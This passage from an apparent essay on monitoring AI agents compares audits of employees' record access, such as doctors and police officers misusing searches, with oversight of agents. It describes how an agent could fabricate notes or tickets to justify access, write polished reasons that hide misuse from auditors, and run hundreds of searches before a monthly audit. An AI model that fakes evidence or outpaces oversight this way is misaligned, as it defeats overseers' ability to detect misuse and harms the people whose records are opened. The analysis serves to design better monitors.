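Even Fabbri and LeFevre's method uses some evidence that employees can create. It can accept a doctor's own note in a patient's file, or the doctor's earlier access to that file, as an explanation for opening it. Such evidence would be particularly easy for an AI agent to produce, because it can often create files and tickets as part of its work. A monitor that looks for independent support therefore has to exclude anything the agent could have written or changed.

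### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Employees can lose rank or pay for misusing records, so requiring a reason may deter some misuse even if nobody can learn much from what people type. The Institute for Justice lists a deputy in Georgia who lost rank and access to sensitive data after running Flock searches on himself, and a Massachusetts officer who was suspended without pay for looking up a woman. The 45% of attempts that ended at Porto's warning could be an example of deterrence, but 93% of those users closed the browser, and Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether some of them mistook the warning for an error. An agent has no salary or rank to lose, so we can't assume a reason field would deter it in the same way.

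Haste also explains many of the bad entries. A doctor who types "CCCC" wants to get back to work. A language model can write a specific, well-phrased reason for every action in almost no time, so replacing employees with agents would probably remove most of the gibberish from the logs. The logs would look better, but auditors would lose an obvious sign that nobody had thought about the reason.

People work slowly enough that a late audit can still prevent some misuse. The Florida officer allegedly made about one search a day for nearly two years, so a review after the first month could have prevented most of the searches. An agent could make 700 searches in minutes, and a monthly audit would come too late to prevent any of them. Matching accesses with other records is easier to adapt to that speed because software can do it before the agent opens a record, provided the other records are up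 to date.

Human misuse also leaves evidence outside the log. An auditor can look for searches made while an officer was off duty, and a victim, such as a former partner or colleague, may complain. An agent has no off-duty hours, and its reasons for straying from the task may not follow a familiar pattern. However, developers can record every command an agent runs and repeat the task with one detail changed, which police forces cannot do with an officer's work.
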